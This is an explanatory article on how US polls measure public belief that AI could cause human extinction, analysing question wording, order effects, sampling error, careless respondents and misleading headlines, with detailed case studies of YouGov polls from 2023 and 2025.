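# Public opinion on AI existential risk in the United States and the effect of question wording

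## How polls measure beliefs about AI and human extinction

Pollsters have asked Americans since at least 2015 about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or escape human control, and many have done so since 2023. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Most polls ask only about extinction.

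Published poll results on AI and human extinction range from 4% to 78%. In 2023, 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. In September 2026, a total of 78% told Public First, a London polling firm, that AI carries some risk of destroying humanity, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report on the poll by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the pollsters asked. Time explains only part of it, since results from 2026 alone range from 27% to 78%. Headlines still tend to treat such numbers as measures of a single belief.

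### What a question can measure

A possibility question asks whether something could happen or poses a risk, without asking how likely it is. For example, a hypothetical respondent who sees about a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century would answer yes when asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, because 2% is more than zero.

A likelihood question asks how probable the outcome seems, and Dana answers "not very likely". Fewer people say yes to such questions. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, and 27% called human extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

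Then the pollster asks how concerned Dana is. She says "somewhat", because even a small chance of everyone dying seems worth worrying about. Concern questions produce high numbers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But the answers are hard to interpret. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that these questions rarely make clear whether people should take the likelihood into account. One person may report how much the danger bothers them now, while another reports how much it would bother them if it came true. The questions also don't usually specify whether the concern is for oneself or for society.

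Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how high it ranks among a person's priorities, without prompting. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of the sample expected extinction but left AI out of their top two.

Finally, a pollster can ask about policy. Dana thinks it is very important that the government keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults called this extremely or very important. But a person can want human control because they worry about hospital errors or lost jobs, without ever thinking about extinction, so support for a policy is weak evidence of what they believe about extinction.

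Dana's answers don't contradict each other, but a journalist who saw only one of them could report that she fears extinction, doubts it, or is more concerned about other issues, depending on which one they saw.

Pollsters also vary the outcome they ask about. Some questionnaires use the word "extinction", which strictly means that no humans are left. Others refer to "the end of humanity" or to AI "destroying" it. A 2023 question from Public First was about a breakdown in human civilisation, which many people might survive. Loss of control is a separate outcome, in which AI systems act on their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. This would not necessarily kill anyone, and people could also use an AI that obeys them to kill on a vast scale. Respondents seem to react to the difference. In a 2023 poll of about a thousand registered voters, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 50%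 were very or extremely concerned about AI causing humans to go extinct, and 70% about AI acting against human values or intentions.

### From a sample to a national figure

Pollsters cannot interview every adult, so they survey a sample. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center starts with a list of US home addresses, picks some at random and sends letters. People cannot volunteer to join its panel. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, according to Pew's *Q&A* of May 2026 on threats to polling. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards after seeing an advertisement. Opt-in panels cost much less and dominate public opinion research on AI. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues classified, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited in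 other ways but made some effort to match the population, and 43% recruited online and made no such effort.

Both kinds of sample overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others, and pollsters correct this by weighting. If adults under 30 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. For a large opt-in survey, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, gave all respondents the same starting weight, then adjusted the weights until the sample matched census figures on age, gender, education, race and region. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses. If people who enjoy online surveys are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, that difference stays in the results and could matter for a poll about AI.

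Chance adds its own error, because a second random sample would give slightly different percentages from the first. The margin of error measures how different. For a sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the simplest version is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if the pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95% of the ranges calculated like this would contain the true value. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually publish this widest margin. For 1,000 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. A result of 50% is then compatible with a true value between roughly 47% and 53%. For a result of 4% in the same sample, the margin is 1.2 points. For a subgroup of 250 people split evenly, it is 6.2 points, so differences between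 small groups need more caution than toplines, the published percentages for the whole sample.

Real margins of error are often wider than the simple formula gives, because weighting reduces precision. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) has 1,036 respondents and a published margin of 4.1 points, while the simple formula would give 3.0. The survey was therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 570 people. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a margin of 2.2 points for Public First's poll of 2,064 adults. That matches the simple formula, so the firm seems not to have adjusted the margin for weighting. The formula is even harder to justify for opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of being included. No poll's margin of error covers errors caused by question wording or by people who answer falsely.

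### Careless and joking answers

False answers are a particular problem for opt-in polls. Some people click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. Pew Research Center calls them bogus respondents, and in 2020 it estimated that they made up 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources. It also found that they tended to pick positive answers, which can skew the results in one direction, while random answers would mostly add noise.

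A tendency to answer "yes" distorts poll results most when few people hold the belief in question. Suppose 7 of every 100 respondents say yes to everything and the other 93 answer truthfully. The poll will show 53.5% for a belief that half the public holds, which is a small error, but almost 9% for a belief that 2% of the public holds, more than four times the real figure.

In Pew's newest test of how common such answers are, in November 2024, Mercer asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions to which the honest answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one trap question. Before screening, 7% of the sample said yes to ten or more of 15 unrelated yes/no questions. After Mercer removed everyone who had failed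 a trap question, the share fell to 1%. In an earlier Pew comparison, the share in probability panels was between 1% and 2%.

The errors are larger among people who say they are young or Hispanic, partly because bogus respondents claim those identities to qualify for more surveys. Among opt-in respondents in another Pew Research Center test, 12% of those under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew noted that the true share rounds to zero.

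Such answers have led to false news reports. In December 2023 an opt-in poll by YouGov for The Economist suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a result that Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called almost certainly wrong. When Pew asked a probability sample, very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. In Britain, the Bible Society has withdrawn a report of rising church attendance after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data behind it, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. AI may worsen the problem. Pew's *Q&A* estimates that one person running five bots, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could collect $30,000 a month.

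Opt-in polls can still come close to probability polls when they measure the opinion of all adults on a common topic, such as approval of the president. Removing every bogus respondent would probably not overturn a finding that half of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI. Small percentages are less trustworthy, especially the share of young adults who choose the most extreme answer on a scale. Question format also matters, because people who say yes to everything can't do so when asked to pick one danger from a list, and may simply choose the first one.

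### Wording, order and "not sure"

Sincere people also change their answers when the wording of a question changes. Pollsters can show this most clearly with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. A difference between two separate polls may have other causes, since the polls usually differ in date and sample too. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

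An order effect is a change in answers caused by earlier questions. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president. Respondents who have just answered questions about deepfakes and killer drones could likewise be more pessimistic when asked about extinction than those who get that question first.

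The order of the answers also affects the results. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick options near the top. Mercer measured this by showing random halves of the sample the same options in opposite orders. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the front raised its share by an average of 7 points, or 3 points among respondents who had not failed a trap question. Some pollsters therefore reverse the scale for half the sample, which spreads the bias evenly but does not remove it.

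Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to call it likely, regardless of its content. Careless respondents show an extreme form of it, but it predates online survey fraud and is more widespread. Pew Research Center notes that it is stronger among people with less education or information. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* found that it can distort estimates of how many people hold a fringe belief and of how beliefs are related to each other. A question that only asks "Do you agree that AI threatens humanity?" encourages acquiescence, which pollsters can reduce by having respondents choose between two opposing statements.

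People may also have no opinion. If the questionnaire has no "not sure" option, they have to skip the question or come up with an answer on the spot. One theory in political science holds that they then average whatever considerations are on their minds. Suppose 40% of a sample think extinction from AI is likely, 40% think it unlikely and 20% have no idea. A poll with a "not sure" option could report 40% for "likely". Without that option, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how the undecided respond. Only 11% of the AI questions that Dreksler and colleagues examined had a "don't know" option.

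### The state of the research

That figure comes from AI SHARE, a database that researchers at Purdue University built with colleagues elsewhere. It holds 1,872 survey items, usually rounded to about 1,800, from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. More than half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023. In the public opinion studies, 88% of the questions concern beliefs and judgements, 4% emotions and 7% behaviour. The database therefore has much more on whether Americans say AI is dangerous than on whether the danger frightens them or affects how they vote. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that existing polls were not yet very useful for building a solid understanding of how the public thinks about AI risks.

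The reviewers also found very few good tracking studies, in which comparable samples answer the same questions year after year. Germany had a monthly survey of a thousand people from 2020 to 2024, but the reviewers knew of no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. Without one, a rise from one poll to the next may reflect new wording, a different place in the questionnaire or a switch from telephone to web rather than a change in opinion.

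The gap has narrowed since the review appeared in January 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two survey waves with the same core questions, conducted in February–March and June–July 2026, each with about 1,300 members of a probability panel. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* draws on five years of Pew's surveys, and Gallup (2026) has tracked general attitudes to AI with Bentley University for several years. There is less data over time on extinction itself, though YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 and 2026.

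## The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025

YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults online for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% said it was likely that AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). An Android Central column about the poll, *AI can do a lot of things*, ran under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The 53% figure is correct, but most of those respondents gave a weaker answer than the headline suggests.

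### What YouGov asked

The poll asked "How likely do you think it is" that each of five predictions about AI "will come true at some point in the future". The table paraphrases the first four predictions and quotes the last.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep getting better but never become more intelligent than humans | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
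| AI will be able to match humans at every intellectual task | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become so advanced that it will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it anymore | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

In the poll, 20% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "very likely" and 34% called it "somewhat likely". The combined figure is 53% rather than 54% because YouGov rounded each figure separately. Nearly two-thirds of this majority chose "somewhat likely", which one respondent may use for a 30% chance and another for a 60% chance. Another 32% answered "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all", so about two-thirds of the whole sample picked one of the two middle answers.

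The question also had no deadline. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 and someone who expects it in the year 3000 would both answer "likely". Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long enough period. If the chance of destruction were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance within t years would be 1 − 0.999^t, which is 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and more than 50% after 693 years. Few respondents will have calculated this, but a person can think that AI will probably destroy humanity at some point and still feel safe for the next few decades.

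Respondents may also have understood "destroy humanity" differently. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, would have given mostly the same answers as the majority. The column mentions extinction but mainly describes scammers and propagandists using AI until society becomes a dystopia, which would not require killer robots.

Respondents could not answer "not sure", although YouGov offered it on most of its other AI questions. Fewer than 1% skipped the item. On the previous question, about whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, 13% chose "not sure". If those respondents were also undecided about destruction, the share of the sample who really thought it likely was between 40%, if all of them chose "likely", and the reported 53%, if they all chose "unlikely".

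The published margin of error for this opt-in sample is 3.1 points, wider than the 2.3 points given by the simple formula, presumably because of weighting. With that margin, the 53% result is compatible with a true value of 50%.

Respondents answered up to 22 other questions about AI before the five predictions. YouGov asked whether they had ever mistaken something made by AI for something real (56% said they had) and whether a romantic relationship with a chatbot is acceptable (83% called it unacceptable). These questions may have made people gloomier about AI, an order effect that this poll cannot measure.

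### Differences between groups

| Group | Very likely that AI will destroy humanity | Total likely |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 48% |
| Women | 21% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 17% | 45% |
| Aged 30–44 | 23% | 58% |
| Aged 45–64 | 23% | 59% |
| Aged 65 and over | 13% | 47% |
| White | 20% | 55% |
| Black | 16% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 58% |
| Democrats | 15% | 48% |
| Republicans | 27% | 57% |
| Independents | 16% | 56% |
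| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 56% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 19% | 57% |
| $100,000 or more | 15% | 46% |

If weighting widened the margins of error for these groups as much as it did for the whole sample, they range from about 4 points for women to 9 for Black respondents. The largest gaps by gender, age and income are bigger than chance would usually produce. The gap between Republicans and Democrats is only slightly bigger than that, and the gap between white and Black respondents could be due to chance.

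The parties differ more clearly in the share who answered "very likely", which was 27% among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. But Republicans chose that answer more often for four of the five predictions overall, including the prediction that AI will never surpass human intelligence (29% against 19%). Part of the gap may therefore come from Republicans being more willing to pick the strongest answer, although different Republicans may simply hold strong opposing views. The pattern is also not settled, since liberals were more worried than conservatives on YouGov's separate concern question in 2026.

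### The people who gave both answers

The 61% who called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence must include some of the people who called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, because the two shares add up to more than 100%:

minimum overlap = 53% + 61% − 100% = 14%

If everyone answered both items, at least 14% of the sample called both destruction and "never surpass" likely. Even if all of the 47% who called destruction unlikely also called "never surpass" likely, they would account for only 47 of the 61 points, and the other 14 would have to come from people who called destruction likely. Allowing for rounding, this minimum is between 13% and 15%. The overlap could be as high as 53%, and it would be about 32% (0.53 × 0.61) if the two answers were independent. The actual figure is unknown because YouGov's tables break each prediction down by age, party and so on, but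 not by the answers to the other predictions. It is possible that nobody called both "very likely", since those shares are only 20% and 22%.

Acquiescence is one explanation. Respondents rated five statements in a row on the same scale, and a majority called each one likely. The five totals add up to 301%, so respondents called three of the five likely on average. YouGov (2026) reported a similar result from a poll for The Economist in May and June 2026, which used five statements adapted from comments by Pope Leo XIV and by leaders and critics of the AI industry. Majorities agreed with most of the statements, although some supported AI and others criticised it. For example, 83% agreed that AI cannot know what love, work or friendship mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace it to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationships. This is weak evidence of acquiescence,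 though, because a person can consistently believe both.

Two other comparisons within the Yahoo poll are stronger evidence. At least 24% of respondents (63 + 61 − 100) said it was likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These beliefs are hard to combine. An AI no cleverer than a person might still be too fast to stop, but the second statement attributes the loss of control to AI's intellect.

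The other comparison is with the question just before the list, in which 47% said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, 29% said equally positive and negative, and 10% said mostly positive. Since 53% then called the destruction of humanity likely, at least 6% of the sample must have called it likely without having called AI's effect mostly negative. The figure was at least 16% among Black respondents and at least 15% among Hispanic respondents. It is hard to see how AI could destroy humanity and have an equally positive and negative effect on it. A respondent who had a 30% chance in mind might give both answers, but would then be using "likely" for a lower probability than most readers of a headline would assume. The earlier question also let people choose between positive and negative, so a tendency to agree could not push them towards either.

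The other explanation is that most of these answers are consistent. AI does not have to be cleverer than people to help them destroy themselves. A government could let a mediocre AI control nuclear weapons, or a terrorist could use one to help make a virus. Hildenbrand thinks roughly this way. The column argues that machines are not intelligent and only their programmers are, but it still describes AI bringing about humanity's fall because people misuse it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, drew a similar conclusion from the university's September 2026 poll, in which Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Many people also don't think AI is very clever. In the 2026 poll for The Economist, 47% of Americans aged 45 and older said that AI is worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 17%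 said it is about the same and 14% said it is better.

The differences between men and women also suggest that people read the statements before answering. Both called about three of the five predictions likely on average, but they differed on which ones. Men were 12 points more likely than women to expect AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change, and women were 10 points more likely than men to expect it to destroy humanity. A general tendency to say "likely" would have raised both figures for the same group. There is also no clear sign of careless respondents, who often claim to be Hispanic or under 30. Hispanic respondents called more predictions likely than white or Black respondents did, at 3.2 on average, but respondents under 30 called fewer likely than any other age group, at 2.9.

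Both explanations are probably partly right. YouGov could have estimated how much each contributes by adding a reversed item, such as "AI will never destroy humanity". If people answered consistently, the 47% who called destruction unlikely would call the reversed item likely, and the two shares would add up to 100%. Anything above that would be a sign of acquiescence. In the simplest model, a share a of respondents call every statement likely, and everyone else answers consistently. If L is the share who call destruction likely and R the share who call the reversed item likely, then:

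a = L + R − 1

share of the other respondents who expect destruction = (L − a) / (1 − a)

If R were 67%, a would be 0.53 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.20, or 20%, and about 41% of everyone else (0.33 / 0.80) would expect destruction. The model would somewhat overstate acquiescence, because a person who thinks the chances are fifty-fifty might sincerely call both outcomes somewhat likely.

The best design would show each version to a random half of the sample, so that nobody sees both and tries to make their answers match. YouGov did this elsewhere in the same questionnaire, when it asked about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. One half of the sample also read a quotation from President Trump defending the demolition. The quotation made almost no difference, with 26% approving in both halves.

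A forced-choice item would ask respondents whether it is closer to their view that AI will eventually destroy humanity or that humanity will survive it, so they could not agree with both. If about half of Americans still chose destruction, acquiescence could not be the main reason for the 53%. If far fewer did, the original format probably inflated that figure. Gallup has used this format for a milder question, whether AI is just another technological advance or a threat unlike earlier ones, and found Americans split.

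### How news outlets restated poll results

Android Central's headline turned "likely" into "will". The prediction in the poll did contain the word "will", but respondents rated how likely it was, and "somewhat likely" leaves plenty of room for doubt. An accurate headline could have said that 53% of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that AI will one day destroy humanity. The column lists all five results correctly, but its introduction says that most Americans expect AI to surpass the abilities of ordinary people, when 61% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

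Jain's headline about The Argument's poll made the opposite change. It said 25% of voters think AI "could" end humanity and don't care, but these voters had called extinction likely, not just possible. "Don't care" also overstates the result, because they had merely left AI out of their top two issues.

In an earlier example, a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. Slashdot's headline, "AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say", dropped the "could" and so presented a possible danger as a present one.

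Some outlets report a judgement about risk as an emotion, although someone who tells a pollster that AI carries a moderate risk may not be frightened at all. The Express Tribune's headline on Public First's poll of September 2026 said that a majority of Americans "see risk" that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams, apparently reporting the same poll, used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

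These changes make it hard to compare polls by their headlines. Jain's headline and The Express Tribune's both use "could", Jain's for the view of a quarter of voters in June 2026 and The Express Tribune's for that of a majority of Americans in September. The Argument had asked whether extinction was likely, while about two-thirds of Public First's respondents saw a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk of something they think unlikely, so the two results could differ this much even if nobody had changed their mind. A reader who saw only the headlines might still conclude that belief in the danger had more than doubled over the summer.

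## YouGov's two polls of April 2023, which tested question order and wording

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, while 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not concerned at all and 13% were not sure.

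This was the last of three questions. YouGov had first asked whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and 63% said that it probably would or already had, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until January 2024. The next question was about a six-month pause in some AI development. It mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders calling for such a pause, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that these questions had primed people by putting danger in their minds just before the question about extinction.

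YouGov responded with a second poll, conducted between 7 and 11 April, of 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totalling 46%. YouGov described the results as almost identical, even though it had changed the questionnaire in five ways.

### The five changes

YouGov answered its critics most directly by changing the question order. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the pause question to after the ones about extinction. Respondents might still have seen the open letter in the news, but the survey no longer mentioned it before asking about extinction. If the old order had inflated concern, these changes should have lowered it.

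YouGov also began by asking how likely humanity was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. These questions could have raised or lowered the concern people then reported about AI. Someone who has just said that extinction doesn't concern them may say the same about AI to be consistent. But several questions in a row about the end of humanity could also make people more worried than a single question would.

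YouGov also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and put the concern question only to people who had not called it impossible, as 10% did. This was to avoid making people assume that AI could end humanity. The filter probably changed the total little, since most people who think something is impossible would say they are not concerned about it. YouGov's percentages are shares of the whole sample, including those who were not asked the question, so the 46% who were concerned make up about 51% of the 90% who were asked.

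AI was also now listed as one of nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov took the list from several sources, including an earlier poll in which people named causes in their own words. AI may seem less alarming next to nuclear war, but a person working through a list of disasters may also get into the habit of answering "somewhat concerned".

The last change, from all adults to adult citizens, matters least because non-citizens are less than a tenth of American adults. Even if concern were 20 points higher among them than among citizens, leaving them out would lower the total by less than 2 points.

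### What the matching results show

YouGov made all five changes at once and did not assign people to the two questionnaires at random, so the effects of the changes could have cancelled out. If the old order had raised concern by 6 points and the new opening questions about extinction had also raised it by 6 points, both polls would show 46% even though the critics were right about priming.

Chance could hide a smaller effect. The simple margin of error is 0.7 points for the original poll and 3.1 points for the follow-up. For the difference between them it is:

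√(0.7² + 3.1²) = 3.2 points

The five changes together could therefore have raised or lowered concern by about 3 points without YouGov noticing.

A split-sample experiment would have shown whether question order affected the answers. If YouGov had asked a random half of its 20,810 respondents about extinction before asking about the pause, and the other half afterward, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 1.4 points.

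The two polls also match only in the share of people who were concerned. AI Impacts gives the share who were not concerned as 40% in the original poll and 47% in the follow-up. The 47% must include some of the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible, because otherwise those two groups and the 46% who were concerned would add up to 103%. Only about 7% in the follow-up were neither concerned nor unconcerned, compared with 13% who were not sure in the original poll. A 7-point change in the "not concerned" share is more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the option to call extinction by AI impossible gave some undecided people an answer they were comfortable with. Concerned Americans outnumbered unconcerned ones by 6 points in the original poll, but the two groups were about equal in the follow-up.

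Still, the follow-up makes a large priming effect unlikely. If the old order had added 20 points, the other changes would have had to add almost exactly as much to hide it. YouGov says that another survey company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results. So the 46% doesn't seem to depend on people having just read about profound risks, though a smaller order effect is possible.

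### AI among nine causes of extinction

The follow-up also allows a comparison that the original poll did not. YouGov's article gives the level of concern for all nine causes, and the radio station 98 Rock published the likelihood figures for all nine in *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
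|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood. It was the only cause that more people were concerned about than thought likely, though by only 2 points. For an act of God, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may see such an ending as just, or at least as something nobody should try to prevent.

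A quarter of Americans called it at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, so "somewhat likely" can't mean much to some of them. On average, respondents called 4.6 of the nine causes likely and were concerned about 4.2. These results make AI's 44% less striking, though it is still 19 points above the figure for aliens.

One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes. Some may have meant it, but this group would also include anyone who answered "concerned" to everything indiscriminately. Even if the whole group did that, 40% of the other respondents were concerned about AI ((46 − 10) / (100 − 10)), so such answers can't explain most of the concern about AI. The group would not include people who said "concerned" to most of the list but not to aliens.

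Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). The gap was about as wide for extinction in general (62% against 29%), so it is little evidence of a difference specific to AI. Thirty percent of the youngest group called human extinction within a decade at least somewhat likely, compared with 13% of the oldest. Careless respondents often claim to be young, but they probably don't account for the whole gap. If they did, young people would also have appeared more concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, but YouGov found no age difference for either.

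Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). YouGov did not adjust the comparison for age, so the gap on AI may partly reflect younger people using AI more. Opt-in panels may also overrepresent frequent users, which would inflate the national figure for concern about AI. If the sample had 10 points too many frequent users and 10 points too few people who never use AI, that figure would be about 2.6 points too high (0.10 × 26).

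98 Rock greatly overstated one of YouGov's results. It wrote that 18% of people think humanity will be gone within ten years, but those respondents had called this at least somewhat likely.

### Extinction in general and the conjunction fallacy

Before mentioning any cause, YouGov had asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. 43% were at least somewhat concerned, 3 points fewer than when the poll later asked about AI ending it. This seems backwards, because extinction by AI is one form of extinction.

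A 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons was 23 points, and the gap is larger still when all nine causes are taken together. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about all nine, so 83% were concerned about at least one. Since 43% said they were concerned about extinction, at least 40% of the sample must have been concerned about a particular cause of extinction without saying they were concerned about extinction.

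YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, a term from psychology for judging a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. The name comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, who started from a basic law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Human extinction caused by AI can't be more probable than human extinction from any cause, because every future that includes the first also includes the second.

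Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda, not how probable it was.

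The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would have made their answer reasonable. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 students rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gave the students no reason to read "bank teller" that way. Eighty-two percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Another of their experiments is closer to YouGov's result. They asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and asked a different group about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every word of the first kind also has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, and a nuclear war or a hostile AI may likewise be easier to picture than "the end of the human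 race".

But YouGov asked about concern, and concern is not a probability. The law still applies if people work out their concern in a particular way. Suppose that a person's concern about each cause is the probability p that it ends humanity, multiplied by b, how bad that would be. Since humanity can end only once, their concern about extinction in general is the sum over all causes:

general concern = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + …

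The sum must be at least as large as each of its terms, unless some b is negative. This holds even if the person thinks extinction by AI would be worse than extinction by an asteroid, because the sum includes the AI term. A person who calculated like this could be less concerned about extinction in general than about extinction by AI only if they would welcome extinction from some other cause, such as an act of God.

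Few people calculate like this, and YouGov did not ask them to. Concern can also depend on whether anyone is to blame or could still prevent the disaster. Someone might accept that humanity will die out one day, as other species have, and still be alarmed that a company could cause this with a computer program. That would not be a mistake about probability, so the answers do not justify calling the result a conjunction fallacy. It is safer to conclude, as YouGov also did, that people are more likely to express concern when a question names a cause.

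Even that is not certain, because the general question always came first. By the time respondents reached the nine causes, they had answered several questions about the end of humanity, which may have made them more worried. YouGov could have checked this by asking a random half of the sample the general question last.

The poll's likelihood questions come closer to a real test, since the law applies to them directly. While 51% of respondents said that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next 1,000 years, 70% said that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe it out. This looks like a conjunction fallacy, but the 19% who were unsure about the next 1,000 years could account for the whole gap if they all called nuclear extinction likely. YouGov's article also mentions no time limit for the nine causes, so a few people may have been thinking of a nuclear war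 more than 1,000 years away.

Two polls from 2026 allow a similar comparison. In February and March, YouGov found that 41% of adult citizens were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. About a month later, YouGov (2026) asked a different sample about AI, and 45% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the first figure would be expected to be at least as high as the second, but again it is lower. The gap could easily be due to chance, because the published margins of error, about 3 and 3.8 points, give a margin of about 4.8 points for the difference. The contexts also differed. The first survey covered technology in general, including television and smartphones, which most Americans like. In the second, respondents had just answered questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and the military use of AI.

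### The experiment on a six-month pause

YouGov ran one true split-sample experiment in the follow-up, on the pause question rather than the extinction question. The pause question had also had a problem in the original poll. YouGov (2023) had told people about the technology leaders and their fears but mentioned no arguments against a pause. Sixty-nine percent of the sample supported a pause, and 41% supported it strongly.

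In the follow-up, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The plain version asked only whether they supported or opposed the pause. Another used the original wording. The balanced version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose |
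|---|---|---|
| 3 April, supporters' arguments | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April, supporters' arguments | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April, both sides' arguments | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. The experiment was too small to show that. With 1,000 people divided between three versions, each group had about 333, and the margin of error for the difference between the plain version and the original wording is:

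1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) = 0.075, or 7.5 points

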